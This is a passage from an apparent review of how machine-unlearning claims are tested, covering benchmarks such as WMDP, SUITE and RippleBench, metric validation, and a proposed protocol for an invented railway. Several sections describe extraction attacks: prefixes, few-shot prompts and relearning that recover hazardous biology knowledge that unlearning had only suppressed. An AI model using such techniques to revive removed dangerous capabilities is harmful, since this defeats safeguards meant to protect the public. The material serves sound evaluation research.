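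Damage can't be the only reason, because the SimNPO model is about as badly damaged (29% on the boundary questions, 37% on MMLU) and still reveals most of the hazardous answers. The attack also matters, since Łucki and colleagues got 53.9% from the public RMU version of Zephyr with their prefix, while Diamant and colleagues got only 36.4% with theirs.

In the cybersecurity results, RMU leaves Llama plainly broken. The model scores 26.6% on the forget questions and the same under the strongest extraction test, the lowest extraction score in that part of the study. Those two scores alone would suggest perfect removal, but the model also scores only 25% on the boundary questions and 23% on MMLU, so its low forget scores may reflect general damage. The same doubt applies to Maharjan and Liu's Llama models, which did badly on questions about Musk and about everyone else.

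Some of these models' answers probably no longer depend on the question. When Diamant and colleagues added sample questions and answers before the biology forget questions, Llama scored exactly 24.67% (314 of 1,273) with all three sets of samples after SimNPO, and with two of the three after RMU. A model that chose the same letter every time would produce this kind of repeated score.

Harmless knowledge that a model seems to have lost isn't always gone either. After erasure of language memory, Zephyr scored 28% on the boundary questions, but 93% when the prompt began with other boundary questions and their answers. Starting with ordinary biology questions and answers from MMLU also raised its score on the hazardous questions from 26.6% to 55.8%, so the method had suppressed both kinds of knowledge without removing either.

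### How far to trust the boundary questions

With 100 questions, a score of 47% has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is precise enough to establish a fall from 98%, but not to rank methods that score 26%, 28% and 29%. In each field, GPT-5.2 derived 25 categories from WMDP and wrote four questions per category. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions. Language models, including GPT-5.2 itself, judged the biology questions instead of specialists, because specialist review would have taken too long.

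The scores before unlearning are oddly high. Diamant and colleagues asked for PhD-level questions, yet Llama-3-8B answered all 100 in biology correctly, though it scored only 74.7% on high-school and college biology. Both models also scored 96% or 97% in cybersecurity. The questions may cover well-known facts in difficult language, or the right answers may stand out, for example by being longer than the wrong ones. If the models relied on such a clue, a fall to 47% would still show that unlearning had disrupted something, but not that the model had lost half its knowledge of virology. Showing the models the answer options without the questions would be an easy way to check for such clues.

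Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, avoid the problem of small numbers by generating 352,961 questions. A language model turned the WMDP biology questions into 584 topics, a search program found the Wikipedia articles closest to each, and the language model wrote five questions per article. If $A(c')$ is accuracy on article $c'$ before unlearning and $A'(c')$ is accuracy afterwards, the ripple effect at distance $x$ from the topic $c$ is

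$$R(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[A(c')-A'(c')\;\big|\;d(c,c')=x\big]$$

This gives a curve instead of a single retain score. In all eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Che and colleagues released, accuracy fell most near the target. With erasure of language memory, accuracy rose smoothly with distance from the target. With gradient difference and tamper attack resistance, it stayed low even on distant topics. The curves were nearly identical for three other base models, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the base model.

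The distances are rough. The two articles closest to "Agent Orange" were about an album of that name and a food dye called Citrus Red 2. But *PreUnlearn* (2026) supports the general pattern. It measured damage by how improbable ordinary text became to the model, and found that the damage decreased with distance from the forget data but didn't disappear.

### Searching for what was lost

All of these questions are still fixed in advance. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for failures instead. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question whose answer isn't in the forget data, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly. They looked for holes in two ways.

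A language model wrote the adjacent prompts by taking keywords from the forget data and asking harmless questions about them, without using the unlearned model's responses. For the latent prompts, the team trained another language model to write questions, rewarding it most when the unlearned model replied with gibberish. They kept the questions that earned the top reward, then removed those that were invalid or overlapped with the forget data and thinned out near-duplicates.

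A judge model graded every answer from 1 to 10. The percentages below are the shares of prompts on which the unlearned model scored 1. The first three methods removed harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons from Mistral-7B, and RMU removed hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B.

| Method | Adjacent prompts graded 1 (%) | Latent prompts graded 1 (%) | MMLU, before → after (%) | MT-Bench, before → after |
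|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original on retain data | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| NPO with retain data | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 |

The original models got no scores of 1 on the adjacent prompts, and at most 1% of their scores on the latent prompts were 1s. One latent prompt asked how virology relates to sciences such as molecular biology and medicine, and the RMU model couldn't give a coherent answer.

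The 98.7% failure rate means the model failed on 74 of 75 prompts, which were included because it had already failed on them during the search. Keeping only the 75 failures from a search of 100,000 prompts would give a failure rate near 100% for a model that fails less than once in 1,000 prompts. The figure shows that the failures are real and repeatable, but it doesn't measure how often a user would encounter one.

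The 75.2% is better evidence, since nobody chose those 161 prompts for their bad answers. But it covers only questions built around keywords from harmful text, which are rare in ordinary use. MT-Bench also fell by more than a point for the two gradient-ascent methods, so general tests did give some warning, though very little for RMU.

To repair the damage, Ko and colleagues added the discovered questions to the retain data and unlearned again with the random-answer method. Over three rounds, answers to the added questions improved somewhat, but each new search found more damage, and the model scored 1 on 87% to 95% of the newly found questions. Fine-tuning the unlearned model directly on the discovered questions restored more of its answers but also brought back harmful ones. A model trained on a published list of boundary questions could therefore do well on that list while the damage moved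 to other questions.

### Neighbours of an erased object

Image generators have the same problem. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a test built from 79 everyday objects. Its 5,056 prompts, 64 per object, vary the object's size, colour and material, as in "small red metallic chair". The team erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with six methods, generated four pictures per prompt, and used a classifier called CLIP to check what the pictures showed. Three other recognition programs gave similar results.

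| Method | Erased object and its variants still drawn (%) | Other objects drawn correctly (%) | Erased object's attribute appears on another object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

The middle column measures damage to neighbouring and unrelated concepts. Every method lowered accuracy on these by at least 25 points, with the largest losses for concepts close to the erased one. Erasing "blue couch", for example, left the model unable to produce a blue chair, whichever method was used. Weaker erasure didn't reliably protect the neighbours. SPM removed the least of the target object and did the most damage to other concepts.

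The erased models also kept much of what they should have lost. When the team erased a broad category such as "vehicle" and then asked for a car or a red car, 92% to 95% of the pictures still showed a vehicle, compared with 96% before erasure. In seven of the eleven categories, the figure stayed above 80% for every method. It fell most for kitchen objects, from 95% to between 59% and 66%. So after an erasure, a model can still draw the red cars it should have lost but draw worse buses, which it should have kept.

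The right-hand column comes from prompts that name two objects and give an attribute to the one that should be missing. When asked for a wooden bench and a bird, a model that had lost "bench" drew a wooden bird. Saha and colleagues traced this to the model's attention, the mechanism that links words in the prompt to regions of the picture. It had shifted "wooden" from the missing bench to the bird. But the unmodified model also misplaced the attribute in 35% of cases. A model that had never learned the word "bench" might do so even more often, since "wooden" would have nothing else to describe. Without such a model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the increase is a fault in the erasure methods and how much would occur in any model that lacks the object.

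### Marking the line between forgetting and keeping

To measure damage, a tester must first decide which facts the model should keep. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) specified in detail which facts to keep and which to forget for four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Their test, SUITE, lists 25 facts to forget about each topic. They test each fact with direct questions, indirect questions and reverse questions, which give the fact and ask for the topic. Each question has 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them elicits it.

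The retain questions come in up to 16 tiers, ordered from most to least closely related to the forget questions. For Challenger, the closest tier covers the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the Columbia disaster and then other accidents and missions. Further questions have a similar form to the forget questions (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres) or reuse their words (the depth of the Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench).

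The team first removed knowledge of the Challenger disaster from a small Llama model, using simpler training data that contained only direct forget questions and retain questions on related subjects. They then tested the results with SUITE. JensUn++ is their own method.

| Method | Facts known, direct questions (%) | Facts known, all questions (%) | General knowledge (%) | Closest tier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
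| No unlearning | 92 | 100 | 86 | 44 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 85 | 16 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 87 | 0 |

RMU lowered the model's general knowledge score by only two points, but its score on the closest tier of shuttle questions fell to zero. That tier has only about 25 questions, and the original model answered 11 of them correctly, so the individual figures are rough, but the score fell to zero under three of these four methods.

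RMU also failed to remove the facts it targeted, since the model gave each of the 25 under at least one wording. Some of those answers could be guesses. For example, one reverse question asks which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and there were few shuttles. Peleg and colleagues found that the RMU model reacted to the word "Challenger" whenever it was capitalized, but not when it was in lower case. When asked which letter is the first to repeat in "Challenger", the model wrote "Answer" over and over.

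The simpler test was also flawed because it took its retain questions from the training data. After NPO, the score on those questions rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, but the score on new questions from the same tiers fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. The model had memorised the retain answers while losing similar facts that the retain questions didn't cover.

Training on SUITE's own data, which separates what to forget from what to retain more finely, helped every method except RMU. The average retain score under gradient difference rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. Memorisation alone doesn't explain the gains, because the evaluation used different retain questions and included some topics absent from training. Retention was still weakest in the closest tier. After the team removed all four topics in turn, JensUn++ scored 38.7% there and gradient difference scored 17.3%,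 against 44.0% for the original model.

In that experiment, after training with gradient difference, 84% of the model's answers to forget questions were gibberish, which a test that checks only for the forgotten fact counts as success. JensUn++ produced no gibberish because it trains the model to refuse politely. That makes a better product, but SUITE gives the same score to a model that refuses to answer as to one that doesn't know the answer.

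### When nobody agrees where the line is

For the Challenger disaster, most people could agree on which facts a model should forget and which it should keep, but agreeing is harder in biology. One of WMDP's forget questions asks which of four substances isn't a component of the common whooping-cough vaccine. Li and colleagues deliberately chose questions close to hazardous knowledge, but a medical student would expect a model to answer this one, and WMDP counts a correct answer as a failure of unlearning.

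Ko and colleagues excluded any question whose answer appears in the forget data from their test of what the model should retain. Their biology forget data came from research papers full of harmless material, so this rule excluded nearly nine in ten of the adjacent questions written for RMU. If the forget data define COVID-19, the model may lose that definition, and the loss would not count as damage. A developer could therefore make a method look more precise just by collecting broader forget data.

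The same result can count as success or failure, depending on what the model is supposed to lose and what it is supposed to keep. Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell much more on WMDP's questions than on their own questions about the closest Wikipedia articles. They infer that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts intact. But if those articles contain knowledge that everyone should have, a developer would want accuracy to fall less there.

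Some loss near the target may be unavoidable. Rinberg and colleagues cite an argument that a model can rebuild a removed capability from harmless pieces, so removing it completely would mean removing the pieces too. They decline to specify the ideal curve between a large loss at the target and none far away. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that in fields with both harmful and beneficial uses, the two kinds of expertise share internal representations, so changing one disturbs the other. TOFU's invented authors don't have this problem, so good results on them may not carry over to such fields.

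A narrower target would reduce the conflict. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as the link between a question and its answer. When a model says that Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*, only the prediction at "Carrie" has to change, and the rest of the sentence is ordinary English. This definition protects much of what should remain, but it treats a fact as a response to one question. A model could lose that link and still name King when asked who wrote *Carrie*, which SUITE would count as a leak.

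When particular records are to be deleted, retraining can help decide which losses count as damage. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a study of image classifiers, counts an unlearned model's error as damage only if a model retrained without the deleted examples would still get the answer right. Any loss that retraining would also cause is treated as a consequence of the request. For weapons knowledge, though, people who disagree about the vaccine question would also disagree about whether to leave the vaccine papers out of the retraining.

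## How should a claim of removal be tested?

Static test sets are the right place to start, even though they can't prove removal. Anyone can rerun them with little effort, and two teams that use the same test set can compare their methods directly. In an adaptive test, each model gets different questions, so a difference in scores may come from the questions. Static test sets are also good at catching obvious failures. If a model is supposed to have lost its knowledge of Stephen King but still names him as the author of *The Shining*, the developer doesn't need a more elaborate test to know that the removal failed.

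*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) sensibly suggests using ordinary scores for routine work and tests that alter the weights for a final audit before release. The latter are saved for the audit because they need access to the model and more computing.

### Right order, wrong level

Static lists can also rank methods fairly well. Shah and colleagues compared the ranking from their graph-based questions with the ranking from RWKU's probes, using Spearman's rank correlation:

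$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1. The correlation for removal was 0.87 with RWKU and 0.79 with TOFU. For retention it was 0.75 and 0.58. With twelve methods, 0.87 means that a method typically moves a little under two places between rankings, and 0.58 means that it moves about three.

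A rank correlation uses only the order of the methods, so two tests can rank them identically and still give very different leak rates. In the results from Shah and colleagues, the rankings of twelve methods on one-step and three-step questions have a correlation of 0.97. The best method on both is ULD (unlearning via logit difference), which uses a helper model to offset the main model's predictions. It leaks on 11.2% of one-step questions but 28.1% of three-step questions, which is about as much as the worst method leaks on one-step questions (28.3%). A developer who relied on the one-step questions would have chosen the best method but badly underestimated how much it leaks, unless most of the extra correct answers were guesses.

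The two tests in the RWKU comparison are also similar. Both prompt the model to state facts in words and neither alters the model, so they could agree while missing the same hidden knowledge. Rankings change more when the tests differ in kind. For the five methods that WMDP++ tried on Llama in biology, scores on ordinary forget questions have a correlation of only 0.1 with scores under the strongest extraction test. Erasure of language memory ranks last on the ordinary questions but second under extraction.

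Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of unlearning methods. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU with a combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness, and gradient difference came last. It came first when they left out the privacy score, which uses membership inference tests to measure how closely a model resembles a reference model that never saw the answers. On a forgetting scale from 0 to 1, gradient difference scored 0.97 and the reference model only 0.31. Gradient difference had suppressed the right answers far below the reference model's level, and only the score that included privacy penalised this.

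### What the tests cost

The published costs of three tests are hard to compare because they cover different things.

| Test | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Over $200,000 | Creating the questions, once |
| Graph-based questions | 228 to 1,942 model calls per person | Building one person's graph, once for each original model |
| STACE | $0.192 per successful hypothesis | Language-model agents that design and run the test |

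Shah and colleagues attribute the WMDP figure to the test set's creators but don't break it down. It comes to about $55 for each of the current 3,668 questions. Reusing the questions costs almost nothing by comparison, so the average cost per test falls each time another team runs WMDP.

The graph method needs at least three calls for each point in the graph, so a graph of 140 points would take about 420. Checking for duplicate names and repeating failed calls account for the higher totals. Graphs for all 200 people in RWKU would take between 45,600 and 388,400 calls, which would cost $46 to $388 at an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per call. The same graphs can be reused for any number of unlearning methods applied to the same original model. They can't replace WMDP, though, because the method works poorly for expert knowledge.

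For STACE, Xue and colleagues estimate that each round costs $0.081. Dividing that by the 42% success rate in their cost trial gives the $0.192 per successful hypothesis. At the 68% success rate of their main experiment, it would have been about $0.12. They don't mention the cost of running the image generator or of the people who compiled the research papers that the agents consult.

Cost per success is also a poor measure for a removal claim. It falls as the erasure gets worse, and it is undefined when every hypothesis fails, as happened with Superman under MACE. Ten rounds cost about 81 cents in either case, which is a more useful figure for planning a test.

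### What adaptive tests should report

An adaptive test can give different results each time it is run. In the main STACE experiment, four of the ten hypotheses brought back Pablo Picasso's style. In another run from the same default starting hypothesis, only one did. When Xue and colleagues started from a hypothesis that had worked for airplanes, two succeeded, which the researchers count as an improvement. With ten attempts per run, chance could explain these differences. Testers should repeat the whole search several times and report how much the results vary.

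The result also depends on who is testing and their budget. RMU held up fairly well against five standard prompt attacks, but a prefix designed for unlearned models recovered much more of the removed knowledge. Spending more on each attempt doesn't always help. STACE's success rate was 38% with small language models at $0.045 a round, 42% with the standard ones at $0.081, and 40% with large ones at $0.195. The money might have been better spent on more attempts, although the small models' hypotheses were less original.

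A report should state the tester's budget in attempts, computing and people's time, and what access the tester had. Without these details, a finding of no leaks means little, because the tester may have searched for only ten minutes. Testers should also decide in advance when to stop, for example after 500 attempts or the third confirmed leak. Otherwise a developer can end the search while the results still look good, or a critic can keep searching until they find a leak.

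Testers should also publish when each failure occurred, because an average can hide the pattern. Under UCE, eight of ten concepts reappeared in the first round, and the other two didn't reappear in ten rounds. Xue and colleagues count each of those two as 11, which brings the average round of first success to 3.0, and write that UCE takes more exploration than most methods. A list of all ten results would have shown that most concepts reappeared immediately.

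A running count of distinct failures also helps a reader to judge whether the search was long enough. If attempts are random draws, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one reveals a new kind of failure is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts so far and $f_1$ is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once. Suppose 200 attempts reveal 12 kinds of leak, 5 of them only once. The estimate is 2.5%, so another 200 attempts would probably find more. Adaptive attempts aren't random draws, which makes this a rough guide, but a count that is still climbing when the money runs out is a clear warning.

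Most adaptive tests rely on an automated judge, and the judge's two kinds of error matter in different situations. A tester who claims to have found a leak should have a person confirm it. This is cheap, since one confirmed leak is enough. A tester who finds nothing has to worry about leaks that the judge missed. If the judge catches a share $s$ of real leaks and the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ random queries is $(1-sp)^n$, and the upper bound on the leak rate rises from $3/n$ to

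$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{sn}$$

With 300 queries and a judge that catches 80% of leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is 1.25%, compared with 1% for a perfect judge. This bound applies only to the random part of a test. No such formula covers an adaptive search, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones.

Publishing a test's findings can make later tests less reliable. Xue and colleagues want STACE's reports to help developers improve their methods, but a developer can use a list of successful strategies as training data. The model could then pass the next test without having lost the capability or concept. Testers can publish some strategies and withhold others, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its private attack on unlearned models.

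### Testing the tests

Before trusting a test that finds no trace of the removed knowledge, a tester should check whether it gives the right answer on models known to have or lack that knowledge. Dorna and colleagues checked twelve metrics this way using OpenUnlearning, a shared software framework for running unlearning methods and tests. All twelve score a model on the same material, TOFU's 400 questions about the 20 authors to be forgotten, so the study compares scoring rules for a fixed test set.

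The researchers trained 60 versions of a small Llama model. Thirty learned the facts about these authors from the original questions and answers, paraphrases, or biographies. The other thirty didn't learn these facts, but some of them trained on the same questions with wrong answers or on biographies of celebrities, so that a metric couldn't separate the two groups by the style of the text alone. A metric's faithfulness is its AUROC for telling the two groups apart.

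They then took about 400 unlearned models and measured whether each metric's verdict survived two changes. One was quantization, which stores the weights less precisely and adds no information. The other was relearning on the forget data. Models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness didn't count, nor did those that the metric itself judged not to have forgotten. If $m$ is the amount of knowledge that the metric detects, the two robustness scores are

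$$Q=\min\!\left(1,\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\Delta m_{\text{reference}}}{\Delta m_{\text{unlearned}}}\right)$$

where $\Delta m$ is the rise during relearning. (The paper's text swaps "before" and "after", but $Q$ makes sense only this way round.) If the unlearned model's score rises by 0.4 and the reference model's by 0.2, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model regained the facts faster than the reference model learned them, so the metric had probably missed something. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any part is low.

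These are the results for six of the twelve metrics:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Overlap in wording (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
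| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength measures how little of the right answer's opening a model needs before it can finish the rest. Exact memorization uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens each time it predicts the next one. This help inflated the scores of editing methods because their tests looked for a new fact, but it makes a test stricter when the aim is to find an old fact that should be gone.

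The main weakness of this study is its faithfulness score. The 60 models either learned the facts normally or never saw them, and none had learned them and then had them suppressed. Distinguishing knowledge from ignorance is easier than distinguishing suppression from ignorance, which Kaleem could barely do with ordinary questions. The relearning score partly addresses this weakness, and most of the metrics do worst on it. The study also covers only one small model and one test set, as Dorna and colleagues acknowledge.

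*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with thirteen metrics on a model that handles images as well as text, and found a different winner. BLEU, another measure of overlap in wording, came first with 0.950. ROUGE-L came second with 0.921, whereas ROUGE had ranked eighth of twelve in the earlier study. Extraction strength wasn't among the thirteen. A tester should therefore check the candidate metrics on the kind of model and data in question, rather than adopt the top metric from either paper.

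Combining a good metric with others can also hide the difference it detects. In the same paper, a statistical comparison of truth ratios separated models with and without the knowledge almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.991. Chen and colleagues then included it in a composite score for forgetting. The model that had learned all the material and had not been through unlearning scored 0.687 on this composite, and the reference model, which had never learned the material, scored 0.696. A score that hardly distinguishes these two models can't support a removal claim. Eight of the ten unlearning methods scored higher than the reference model, which would be impossible if the score measured how close a model came to never having learned the material.

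### Fine-tuning before release

OpenAI used a stricter kind of test to help decide whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. Before the release, a team at the company tried to make the models as dangerous as possible, a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on cybersecurity challenges in a coding environment. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable than other open models. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

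OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that anyone can alter a model once its weights are public, so a risk assessment has to include the alterations that a malicious person could feasibly make. OpenAI did the fine-tuning with its own advanced training tools and failed to reach the "High" level. That result is more reassuring than the same failure by a tester with a single graphics card, but it comes from one team, with an interest in the release, using the methods of 2025. People can later apply better methods to the same weights, which OpenAI can't recall.

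OpenAI's test measured what the model could be made to do, not whether it had lost something. An attacker benefits equally whether fine-tuning revives old knowledge or teaches new skills, so the difference doesn't matter for a release decision. It matters a great deal for a removal claim, because only revived knowledge counts against the claim. A model could pass OpenAI's test with plenty of residual knowledge, as long as that knowledge didn't add up to a dangerous capability, while a model that had completely lost a subject could fail because it relearned the subject quickly.

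### A protocol for an invented railway

Ren and colleagues want evaluations to match what an unlearning method is meant to achieve. Evaluations should also match what the developer says about the result. Suppose a developer teaches a small language model about an invented railway with 30 stations, each with a randomly chosen opening year and architect, and then tries to remove these 60 facts. Because the facts are random, nobody can work one out from another.

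The tester needs three models besides the modified one, ideally with several training runs of each. The original model contains information about the railway. The reference model had the same training without that information. The control model contains the information but was trained to refuse questions about it. Every test of removal has to distinguish the original from the reference before the tester uses it on the modified model. If a test can't also distinguish the control from the reference, it can't support any claim stronger than that the modified model refuses to answer.

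| Claim about the modified model | Test | Evidence that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses direct questions | All 60 facts in several fixed wordings, with repeated answers | It refuses at a rate above a limit set in advance |
| It resists indirect questions | Fixed questions with several steps, other names, languages and formats, then an adaptive search | It reveals no more than the reference model |
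| It resists relearning | Training on half of the stations, then questions about the other half | It improves no more than the reference model |
| It keeps nearby knowledge | Questions about real railways in similar wording, then a search for new failures | It answers as well as the reference model |

A fixed list is enough to test direct questions because it can include every fact. The tester should count refusals, wrong answers and gibberish separately, since only refusals support the claim as worded. Passing gives no information about what the weights contain, and the control model should pass too.

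For indirect questions, the comparison with the reference model accounts for lucky guesses. Suppose the modified model answers 6 of 200 questions correctly and the reference model answers 4. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% margin of about 3 points either way. The developer could then say that, on questions like these, the modified model's score is at most about 4 points higher than that of a model that never knew the railway. The margin would be wider if leaks tended to cluster by station. The adaptive search has no such margin, so the developer should report its budget, its stopping rule and every confirmed leak.

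The relearning test uses different stations for training and testing, so the training text can't supply the answers. Suppose both models score 8% on the held-out stations before training, and afterwards the modified model scores 41% and the reference model 10%. The modified model gained 31 points more, or about 9 of the 30 held-out facts, so it still held much of its knowledge of the railway, even if it had passed both sets of questions. Equal gains would support the claim of removal only for the kinds of training that the tester tried, so it is worth repeating the test with the stations split differently and with unrelated training text.

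Questions about real railways should use the same words as the forget questions, such as "station", "architect" and "opened", because a method that reacts to vocabulary will damage the model's answers to questions containing those words. The tester counts an answer as lost if the reference model gets it right and the modified model doesn't. A general exam is a useful addition but can't replace this test.

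If the model fails any of these tests, the developer may retrain it on the questions it failed. The tester then needs new wordings, a different split of the stations and a fresh search, because the old questions are now in the training data.
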